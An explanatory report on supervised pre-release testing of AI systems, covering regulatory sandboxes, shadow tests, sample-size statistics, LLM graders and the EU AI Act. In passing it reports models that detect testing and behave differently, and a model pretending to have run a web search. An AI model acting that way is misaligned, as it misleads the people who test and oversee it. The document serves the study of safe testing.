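# Testing AI Systems Under Supervision Before Release to Protect Consumers

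## What is controlled testing, and which harms to consumers is it meant to catch?

Controlled testing means trying out an AI system before its general release, under set limits, with someone responsible for watching the results and stopping the test if necessary. The limits may cap the number of participants, the money at stake, the questions the system may answer or the length of the trial. Companies run these tests to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Public authorities take an interest because consumers often cannot protect themselves from a product's faults once it is on sale.

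Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to add a chatbot to its phone app to answer customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines. The chain pays an AI developer for access to the language model behind the chatbot. Other clients use the same model to draft emails, write software and help children with homework. A model like this, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products, is called a general-purpose AI model.

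The chatbot has something much narrower, an intended purpose, which is the use, users and setting that its maker states for it. Here that means adults who ask about non-prescription medicines through the app. The statement matters legally because in Britain, AI software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the MHRA, the country's regulator of medicines and medical devices. It also tells testers roughly which questions to try.

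### Who does the testing

The pharmacy chain will almost certainly test the chatbot itself first, because its engineers already have the product, can change it the same day, and don't have to show embarrassing results to outsiders. But the people who decide whether the chatbot passes work for the company that wants to launch it.

In outside testing, another organisation does some or all of the testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes a programme in Singapore in which model developers, companies that build products on the models, and independent testers evaluate generative AI together, using a shared catalogue of tests. An outside tester can usually report a fault but has no power to stop the launch.

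In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a company's time-limited test of a new product, with or without relief from some rules. Typically the company applies, the two sides agree on a test plan, officials follow the test and the company reports at the end. *Global AI Sandboxes* (Sentinella and Casovan, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for programmes in which companies can apply for relief from rules, and calls government trials that offer money or technical help "innovation sandboxes". *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) separates the regulator's programme from the technical environment in which engineers run their tests, which needs no regulator. A company may have finished its testing, on its own or through an outside tester, before it enters a sandbox, and want only legal guidance.

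Formal approval before sale, as with medicines, is the strictest arrangement. The manufacturer submits evidence, an authority decides, and selling without its approval is illegal. Completing a sandbox test does not count as approval. In the Philippines, for example, a company that has completed its test must still apply to the central bank before offering the product to the public (GSMA, *The Philippines Pioneering Mobile Money Growth*, 2025). But if the pharmacy chain truthfully advertised that its chatbot had taken part in a government testing programme, many customers would conclude that the government had approved it.

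### From the meeting room to real customers

Tests also differ in how far they expose real people to the system, and a simulation workshop exposes nobody. Pharmacists, lawyers, engineers and patients work through invented cases together. For example, a father might ask a chatbot at three in the morning about his feverish baby and be given an adult dose. The participants would discuss who should have stopped that answer and whether anyone would have noticed it. The MHRA held three such workshops in February 2026 for the AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox for medical AI. These workshops are good for identifying duties that nobody has taken on, but they cannot measure how often the software errs, because it need not be running.

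A virtual test runs the AI system on a computer, using prepared or synthetic cases, without affecting real people. The chain's testers might write 2,000 questions with known correct answers, ask each one ten times to see whether the answer changes, and include emergencies that would be wrong to stage with a customer. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, recommended a shared virtual environment because it could not harm customers. One drawback, the FCA noted, was that firms could not use it to observe consumers who didn't know they were in a test. People who know they are trying out a medicine chatbot may well write tidier questions than customers who have a headache.

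A shadow test runs the system in the real setting but only records its outputs, without acting on them. A human pharmacist answers the questions customers type into the app, while the chatbot writes its own answers, which no customer sees. The chain later compares the two sets of answers. Medical researchers also call this method a "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" or "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025). The MHRA calls it real-world testing. In the first round of the MHRA's Airlock, this meant running a product beside doctors on real, anonymised patient data, without using its outputs to treat anyone (*AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). In the second round, "real-world" meant old or synthetic records, so the label alone is a poor guide to how realistic a test was.

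The quality of shadow tests varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that reported such trials between 2015 and 2025. The great majority gave technical accuracy scores, but far fewer had checked the outputs against what was true of the patients. Shadow tests are safe because nobody acts on the chatbot's answers, but this also means that even a careful test can't show what customers would have done with them.

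To learn that, the chain needs a live pilot, a limited test in which the system's outputs affect real consumers. The FCA supervised dozens of live tests of financial products in its sandbox's first year, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes some of the safeguards. One firm was testing fully automated financial advice. Its customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Every firm needed an exit plan so that it could close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

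The pharmacy chain could run a similar pilot with 300 customers at two branches, with a pharmacist reading each of the chatbot's answers before it goes out. But while the pharmacist is checking answers, the pilot measures the chatbot and the pharmacist together, so the chain learns little about how customers would fare with the chatbot alone.

### The harms, and how soon they show

The most obvious danger is injury from bad health advice. For example, a chatbot might suggest ibuprofen for a headache to a customer who takes a blood thinner, and the combination raises the risk of bleeding. If the fault is common, a virtual test will find it within hours, because pharmacists know the dangerous combinations and can try them all. Rare faults are harder to find. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact, and the MHRA warns that these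 may be rare in testing before sale. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous hallucination, a pilot of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a national launch with two million conversations a year would produce about 200 a year.

Engineers can find some privacy losses before any customer uses the product. If the app passes a teenager's question about pregnancy tests to an advertising company, an engineer watching the data traffic will see it. Other losses start when customers type in names and diagnoses that nobody asked for. France's data protection authority worked on this problem with the public employment service, which had built a generative AI tool for jobseekers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority then recommended filters for sensitive terms and standard prompts that encourage users to enter as little personal data as possible.

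Financial loss may be small and frequent, as when the chatbot keeps recommending a branded painkiller that costs four times as much as an identical generic. A few hundred simulated purchases would expose this pattern. Software that gives pension advice is much harder to test for financial harm, because a poor recommendation can look sound for twenty years.

Unfair treatment rarely shows in a single conversation. A chatbot might give full answers to people who write fluent English and short, vague ones to people who do not, yet each answer would seem acceptable when read alone. Testers can find the difference by sending the same question in several wordings and comparing the replies, which is quick for any group they think to test. A live pilot is less likely to reveal the problem, because a small minority among 300 customers may be only four people.

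Deception can be obvious or very hard to detect. If a chatbot claims to be a qualified pharmacist, a tester can catch the lie within a minute. Manipulation exploits people's weaknesses and doesn't require a false statement. For example, the chatbot might dwell on a worried parent's fears until the parent buys vitamins the child doesn't need. To detect this, testers need to compare some weeks of purchases by the chatbot's customers with purchases by similar customers who don't use it.

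Psychological harm and dependence probably take the longest to appear. For example, an anxious customer asks about one symptom, comes back the next night with another, feels worse after each exchange and eventually stops calling the doctor. In the first week of a pilot, testers could mistake this customer's heavy use for satisfaction.

People who are supposed to check an AI system can come to depend on it too. The MHRA concluded from the Airlock's second round that users may check outputs less closely as they get used to a system that is usually right. A two-week pilot therefore observes users when they are most watchful. Over-reliance often comes to light only after someone has been harmed, if at all. The MHRA puts model drift, a gradual change in how well a system performs, in the same category.

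### Why test first, when courts and fines exist?

A country could let companies sell what they like and make them pay for the damage. This works well enough for many goods. Courts and officials spend time only on products that go wrong, and the prospect of a large bill makes companies careful.

It works less well for the pharmacy chatbot. Compensation does not undo a stomach haemorrhage, and a fine does not undo the disclosure of a pregnancy to an advertising company's clients. Customers cannot identify the safer chatbots themselves, because anyone who could tell a right answer about drug interactions from a wrong one would not have needed to ask. This also undermines competition, because customers cannot see the improvement when a chain spends a year making its chatbot safer, and a rival that skipped the work looks just as good and spends less. Careful sellers then drop out because buyers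 cannot recognise care, which economists call adverse selection.

The company knows far more than the regulator. It has the internal test results, the early complaints and the list of shortcuts its engineers took, and after launch it has good reason to keep them to itself. The threat of lawsuits may also deter it less than the theory supposes. Most people with a bleeding stomach will not connect it with a chat three weeks earlier, few will sue over a small overcharge, and the pharmacy chain and the developer of the model can each blame the other. A supervised test gives the regulator some of the evidence while it can still ask for changes.

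But testing takes time, and the delay also does harm. While the chatbot is being tested, a customer on an island with no pharmacist awake at midnight gets worse advice, or none. Nobody records this as an injury caused by the test, and officials are unlikely to lose their jobs over it, so they are always tempted to wait longer than they should. The FCA reported that one firm in its sandbox sent pounds to South Africa in under an hour, at rates between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Customers outside the test kept paying the old prices.

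Designing a decent test costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a bank, and regulators need staff to supervise it. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022), a survey of more than 70 programmes in finance, found that test periods ranged from two weeks to two years, and that some authorities set up a sandbox but received no applicants who were ready to test.

The FCA cited evidence from other industries that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen a product's path to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of its lifetime revenue, and may lower company valuations by about 15%. The underlying studies covered medical technology and drug development, and they estimated the cost of not knowing what the regulator will accept rather than the cost of testing. The FCA used these figures to argue for its sandbox because it expected early contact with the regulator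 to shorten the delay.

Much of the disagreement about testing before release shrinks when one considers what a particular mistake would do. If a chain's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, a customer makes a wasted trip and complains, and the chain corrects the error, so it is sensible to release first and repair later. If the chatbot advises on doses of medicine, a few months of testing seem a small delay compared with the harm a wrong dose could do. The argument for testing first is weakest for slow harms such as dependence, because a short test finds nothing and a long one withholds a useful product for years.

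### From mobile money to AI

The word "sandbox" comes from software, where it means a closed-off part of a computer where engineers can run suspicious code without risk to the rest of the machine. The name is slightly misleading for a regulator's programme, because a live pilot exposes real customers to the system being tested.

Controlled testing was in use before it had that name. In 2004 the Philippine telephone company Globe asked the central bank to let it issue electronic money that people could hold and send on their phones. CGAP's *Regulation of Branchless Banking in Philippines* (2010) explains that Globe's competitor Smart already offered mobile money under a different arrangement, in which banks handed much of the work to the telephone company. There were no established rules for electronic money, according to an account on the Bankers Association of the Philippines website of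 remarks by Nestor Espenilla, a later governor of the central bank.

The central bank allowed both services to run as closely supervised pilots, a method it called "test and learn". Officials looked for risks as the services grew and told the companies to make changes where necessary. In 2009 the bank issued general rules based on this experience. They capped each customer's monthly loads at 100,000 pesos unless the bank approved more, and required every issuer to have a complaints procedure. Most of these details come from GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, which has an interest in praising a regulator that let mobile operators proceed.

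Sources disagree about whether the Philippines' supervised pilot in 2004 was the first regulatory sandbox. John Owens, an adviser on digital finance, calls it the original one in *Why "Regulatory Sandboxes" May Hold the Key to Responsible Digital Financial Inclusion*, published in Innovations, while Buscemi and colleagues say the first was the FCA's 2016 programme. They differ mostly over terminology. The World Bank describes test and learn as a custom arrangement for an individual business, and a sandbox as a more formal programme that firms apply to join. The Philippines did not have a formal programme until 2022.

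The FCA published its plan in November 2015 and opened for applications the following June. Over the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. The FCA considered the year a success. About 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment. These figures measure how testing helped companies. For consumers, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but it did not estimate how much harm testing had prevented.

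Other countries nevertheless copied the idea quickly. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries, but judged it too early for firm conclusions about their overall effect. In 2024, Galvez, Torda and Hao of the Philippine central bank reported in *Accelerating Innovation* that the bank's formal programme had received 13 applications by the middle of the year. They also said it was too soon to measure the programme's effect on the market.

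AI programmes followed while that question was still open. The MHRA launched the Airlock in 2024, Utah passed a law for its own programme that year, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes. In 2025, the Datasphere Initiative, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, counted more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for data, AI or other technology, including 31 national programmes focused on AI.

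## How does a supervised test find a harm, and how much does a clean result prove?

Whichever programme a test belongs to, the people who run it do much the same work in much the same order. Suppose a bank wants to offer an AI assistant to customers who have fallen behind on their bills, and its regulator agrees to supervise the test. (The bank and its figures are imaginary.)

### From the plan to the release decision

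The bank starts by writing down the assistant's intended purpose. The assistant is for adults with a current account who have missed at least one payment. It explains which bills to pay first, works out what a customer can afford each month and drafts letters to creditors. It does not deal with business debts or bankruptcy, and it cannot move money. Each exclusion gives the testers something to try. For example, some customers will ask about bankruptcy, and the assistant should refer them to a human adviser.

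Next the testers list the ways an answer could hurt someone and rank them by severity. They need experienced debt advisers for this, because an engineer might well mark "Pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first" as correct. That advice is sensible for most people, but it could lead to eviction for a family two months behind on the rent.

The testers then decide how to count each harm and which human performance to compare the count with. They also set the results the assistant must achieve and decide which events will stop the live pilot.

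| Harm | Error rate of the bank's own advisers | Result needed in the virtual test | Rule for the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: the assistant tells a customer to skip the rent or ignore a court letter, or passes over a mention of suicide | Too rare to measure | No case in 30,000 | One case stops the pilot |
| Serious: the assistant proposes repayments that the customer cannot afford | 2 in 100 | At most 2 in 100 | More than 5 in the first 100 pauses the pilot |
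| Minor: the assistant gives a wrong phone number or drafts a muddled letter | 6 in 100 | At most 8 in 100 | The testers review these weekly |

If the assistant and the bank's advisers both produce two unaffordable plans in every hundred, the assistant does no worse than the advisers on this measure. For a fair comparison, the advisers answer the same cases as the assistant, and the graders don't know who wrote which answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security firm's research lab, calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 cases per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Showing that a single system's rate is probably below 1% takes only about 300 cases, provided none of them reveals harm.

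A team has to set the limits before it sees the results. If it finds three severe errors after spending two years on an assistant, it will be tempted to argue that two of them were not really severe. Kaur recommends that developers register the harms, target rates, sampling method and decision rule in advance. Buscemi and colleagues report that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise wants sandboxes to have clear entry and exit criteria and safeguards set beforehand. The bank's plan should also name someone outside the product team who can switch the assistant off without asking permission.

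In the virtual test, which comes first, the testers invent thousands of customers with different incomes, debts and ways of writing, and run the assistant on all of them. The shadow test then uses two months of real conversations between customers and the bank's human advisers. From these the testers see how people in debt actually write. A customer may send a photograph of a final demand with the words "what do I do". But the testers don't learn how a whole conversation with the assistant would have gone, because the customers were replying to the human advisers.

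The live pilot has 500 customers. In the first month, an adviser approves every reply before it goes out. After that, replies go out immediately and an adviser reads them within the hour. Six months later, the bank checks whether these customers have kept up their payments, because a repayment plan that looks fine at first can fail months later.

Suppose the virtual test reveals that the assistant treats fortnightly wages as weekly, and so doubles its figure for some customers' incomes. The engineers correct this and rerun the failed cases, which now pass. These passes prove little, because the engineers wrote the correction with those cases in front of them, and small changes of wording can greatly change a language model's answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful requests without trying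 to trick the system under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from a small open model from about one in eight million to more than one in four. The bank therefore needs a reserve of cases that the engineers have never seen, and must remove a case from the reserve once they have seen it.

Repairs can also fail to last. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's AI agent for ordering food and drink, using a Singapore coffee brand as the test customer. In a later round of testing, they found that several fixed faults had come back. So the bank has to rerun the whole test after a repair, including the parts that passed.

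Repeating a test gives a flawed assistant more chances to pass. If the assistant makes a severe error once in 10,000 cases on average, a run of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being clean. If a bank responds to each failed run with a repair that doesn't work and then tests fresh cases, up to three runs in all, it has about a 75% chance of getting a clean run to show its regulator. The final record should therefore list every run, with the version of the assistant, the number of cases and the number of harms.

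Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of cases.

The record also includes the remaining risk, including anything the testers could not check. The bank can then release the assistant to everyone, keep it away from customers with court letters, extend the pilot or abandon the assistant. If customers now wait three weeks to see an adviser, the bank should consider that wait too.

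### How much a clean run proves

Why did the bank ask for 30,000 cases? Let p be the probability that a single case produces a severe harm. The probability that one case passes without harm is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the probability that all n of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI system causes severe harm in 1 of every 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 9.5% chance of revealing any such harm, yet a million uses would result in about 100 severe harms.

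To find out what a clean run rules out, the testers work backwards. They look for the highest value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for estimating the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had, provided they have treated more than 30. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 clean cases. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time.

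If a test finds one harm in n cases, the upper bound on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/n. With one severe error in 30,000 cases, the rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 6,300, and the bank's assistant would fail under its own rule. Bringing the bound back down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases in total, with no second error.

Most published safety tests are far smaller than this. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test questions, and the largest had 2,100. A clean result on all 2,100 rules out rates of harm above roughly 1 in 700. AdvBench, one of the best-known sets, has 520 questions, and a model that causes harm once in 1,000 cases would have a 59% chance of completing it with no failures.

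Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing such tests. If a harm would occur in 1% of cases, 299 clean ones are enough to rule that rate out. Kaur also shows how to choose the size of a test according to how serious a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks an unsafe assistant and an acceptable one are equally likely, and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. When "acceptable" means half the unsafe rate, this takes about 900 clean cases if "unsafe" means one harm in 100 cases, and about 92,000 if it means one in 10,000.

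For even rarer harms, counting clean cases becomes impractical, because a rate of one in a million requires three million clean cases. Software engineers have long faced this problem, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

One way around this is to try to provoke the harm deliberately instead of asking more ordinary questions. The bank could give a skilled debt adviser a day to try to get the assistant to tell someone to skip the rent. Kaur gives the example of an attempt that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails, it gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary questions about a 1-in-1,000 harm. But testers can only learn those success rates by trying the same attack on models already known to be unsafe or safe, and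 Kaur found that developers almost never report doing this.

### Harms that nobody notices

A count of zero harms also depends on how well the testers looked. When a study finds no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long.

No team of advisers is likely to read 30,000 conversations, so the bank will probably use a second AI model as a grader. Suppose this grader catches only 60% of severe harms. A harm then reaches the testers' count with probability 0.6p, and a clean run shows only that 0.6p is below 3/n. Dividing by 0.6 gives

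p ≈ 5/n.

The 30,000 clean cases now rule out rates above 1 in 6,000, and the bank needs 50,000 to get back to 1 in 10,000.

To measure the grader's 60% detection rate, the bank has to mix answers it knows are harmful in with the rest and count how many the grader flags. If it plants 100 and the grader flags 60, the true share it catches could easily be as low as 50%, so a cautious bank would use 6/n. The planted answers should resemble the assistant's own mistakes, because a grader may catch every crude example a tester makes up and still miss a polite, well-organised letter that names the wrong court deadline.

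Graders also raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction that handles both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. If a grader with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of all answers, about 1.7% of all answers are harmful.

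The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a grader catches 60% of harms but flags half of the harmless answers, the bottom of the fraction is only 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. For severe harms, the bank can avoid much of this problem by having a person read every flagged answer.

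Automatic checking can miss most of the problems that human reviewers find, as it did with the coffee-ordering agent. In one batch of conversations, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none. These numbers are small, and the first result is compatible with a true catch rate from 6% to 55%.

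Part of the cause was simple. The AI grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its notes or quality scores to the check that decided whether a conversation passed. That check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the check was worst at catching faults that spread over several messages. In one scenario, a customer fills a basket, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order anyway. The final reply can look polite when read by itself. A debt assistant could fail in the same way if a customer mentions overdue rent in the first message and the assistant no longer takes it into account by the tenth.

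### Small groups need their own cases

Suppose 2% of the bank's customers in debt have a gambling problem. For them, ordinary advice such as "keep some savings where you can reach them quickly" may be dangerous. A random sample of 30,000 customers contains about 600 of them. If all 30,000 cases are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 for customers as a whole, but 1 in 200 for this group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on the safety of medicines, points out that the rule applies in the same way to subgroups such as age groups.

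The bank would have to test 1.5 million randomly sampled cases to rule out harm rates above 1 in 10,000 among gamblers. Deliberately selecting gamblers' cases would require far fewer tests. If 3,000 of these cases showed no harm, the bank could rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, and it would then have to decide whether that is good enough.

Deliberately testing some types of customer more heavily than others distorts the overall average, but testers can correct for this by weighting the cases. If gamblers make up 10% of the test cases and 2% of the customers, each of their cases should count as one-fifth of a case. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this kind of weighting for AI tests in general, using a model of how often each type of situation occurs in real use. Weighting can't account for a type of customer the testers never thought of.

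### What can make the sums wrong

All of these calculations assume that the test cases come from real use, that they are independent and that the product stays the same.

Test cases often differ from real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test questions with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a numerical measure of similarity, the test questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Kaur acknowledges that this doesn't make them bad tests, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers and the real messages came mostly from ordinary users. But a clean result on one kind of question doesn't establish any limit on the harm from another kind. For example, the bank may test its system with invented customers who know their income to the penny, when its real customers may be too frightened to open the envelopes. Some models also detect that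 they are being tested and behave differently.

Test cases are not independent when testers write many of them from a few ideas. Suppose the bank's 30,000 cases are 1,200 stories, each in 25 wordings. An assistant that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the next one too, so the second adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per story and ρ measures how alike their results are. With m at 25 and ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 cases then count as about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but any such clustering makes a clean run less informative.

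Asking the same question more than once is still worthwhile, because language models vary their answers. *The Instability of Safety* found that asking each question once gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5% of questions for one small model. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to a model of the same size. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they made each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they made each one 10,000 times.

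Testers have to be clear about what they are counting. Anthropic sampled five answers from its Claude 2 model for each of 328 test questions, and reported that four questions produced at least one answer more harmful than a plain refusal. Kaur could not work out from that count what share of the answers was harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

The last assumption fails when anyone changes the product. If the developer updates the underlying model, or the bank adds a line to the assistant's instructions, the 30,000 clean cases come from a product that customers no longer use. Customers also change. For example, a rise in interest rates would bring in more people with mortgages, who were rare during the test.

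### Forecasting harms too rare to see

Since 2025, researchers have been looking for ways to learn about rare harms without running millions of cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, because a question can be risky even when the model happens to answer it safely. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few were much larger, and the largest grew in a regular way as the number of questions increased.

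The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The score that only one question in n exceeds then rises roughly linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of questions expected after release.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances. From 900 requests, they forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 requests would be, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is a more dangerous error than being too high.

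Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. The larger sets of requests were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, and both came from the same source. A bank that invents its own test customers has no guarantee that their requests match those of real customers.

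Later methods save effort by deliberately making failures more common. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internals to make it more likely to cause harm, then weighted each of its answers by how likely the original model would have been to write it. With 500 answers, they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given question, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. This requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the supplier of a closed model has but a bank renting it does not.

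Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that models' mistakes on school mathematics problems cluster on a few inputs. On one type of problem, one model made 82% of its errors when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs once they learned where the errors were and sampled more heavily there. Debt advice involves a lot of arithmetic, so a bank might find similar clusters, perhaps among customers with irregular wages. It is less clear that bad judgement clusters in the same way.

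The method Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* requires no access to the model's internals and no more than a few hundred runs. But they measured overlong and repetitive answers to artificial prompts, and they say the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

The most relevant evidence for a company comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which checked forecasts against what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the share of replies that were bad. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

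The forecasts were usually off by less than a factor of two or three, and when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a tester most wants to know about. The worst forecast, of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the real product.

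A bank could do something similar with its old chats between customers and advisers. Like a shadow test, this examines only the next reply, not the conversation that would have followed. In early experiments Williams and colleagues gained little by simulating several turns, which is encouraging, but the coffee-ordering agent's worst faults arose over several turns. Old chats also contain only what people were willing to tell a bank employee during office hours. Replaying a million of them would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

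## What does EU law require of a supervised test, and how are participants protected?

In the European Union, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, determines who has to approve a test, who can stop it and whether the people in it can refuse. It lets companies test an unreleased AI system under official supervision either in a regulatory sandbox, under Article 57, or on real people outside any sandbox, under Articles 60 and 61.

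EU law does not require any company to test an AI system under official supervision or on members of the public. From December 2027, makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring people or judging their credit, will have to test them before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. But they can often do this on their own computers, without involving officials or the public.

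Suppose a start-up in Ghent has written software that reads applications for warehouse jobs and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain wants to try it on 400 people who are applying for 60 jobs at its Belgian depots. One of them is Els, who is 52 and spent four years out of work looking after her father. The start-up trained the software on the chain's longest-serving staff, few of whom had such a gap, and it ranks her 310th. (The start-up, the chain and Els are imaginary.)

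### Testing inside a sandbox

The start-up applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox, and they agree on a plan with a time limit and suitable safeguards. Officials help the start-up look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check whether its remedies work. Because the software handles personal data, the data protection authority must also take part. If the test reveals a significant risk, the start-up must reduce it. If it can't, the national authority can suspend or permanently end the test, and must then inform the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* has the current wording of the rules.

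The start-up will probably begin with a virtual test on old applications. Els applied to the same chain three years ago, so her form may be among them. Article 59 of the Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for projects in the public interest, in areas such as health, transport and public services. A supermarket's recruitment software wouldn't qualify, though a public employment office's might. Even then, the processing must not lead to any decision that affects the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls "particularly challenging". The office could therefore run a virtual or shadow test on this data, but not a live pilot.

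So the start-up needs an ordinary legal ground under data protection law. Els can ask the chain what data it holds about her, and she can often object to its use.

The start-up also needs to know whether its software ranks some ethnic groups lower, which is hard to measure without knowing applicants' ethnicity. European law normally forbids companies to process such data. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that exception. A company can use it only if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. It must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

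Els has more to lose when the start-up moves on to a live pilot, and her rights are unclear if the pilot runs inside a sandbox. Outside a sandbox, the company would need her consent, but Article 57, which governs sandboxes, contains no consent rule. The Act's definition of real-world testing, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces, refers to the conditions in "Article 57 or 60", so a sandbox test may not have to meet both. The authority must agree on safeguards with the start-up, and a careful authority would insist on consent. However, Els takes no part in that negotiation. If the plan left consent out, she would have to rely on data protection law or persuade a court that the consent rule applies anyway.

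Suppose the chain rejects Els because of the ranking and she loses six months' wages. The start-up remains liable for damage under ordinary European and national law. Els could also bring a discrimination claim against the chain, perhaps arguing that a penalty for years spent caring falls mostly on women. She would have to prove her case, which could be difficult because she might never learn how the software ranked her.

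If the start-up kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act. If data protection officials actively supervised the test and gave guidance, they may not fine it either. This protection is narrower than the waivers some American programmes offer, because the rules still apply.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and found. If the start-up asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The public can read the exit report only if both the start-up and the authority agree, so Els has no right under Article 57 to see it. She can read the authority's annual report on the sandbox, or an extract from it. The annual report should cover incidents and lessons but need not name the software that ranked her.

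### Testing outside a sandbox

Without a sandbox, the start-up writes a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, location, length and participants, and how it will monitor the test. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the start-up can treat the plan as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence. The test may last up to six months, and the start-up can extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority.

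The start-up must also register the test in an EU database and obtain a unique number for it. Els is entitled to this number, but by default only the authorities and the Commission can read the test's entry.

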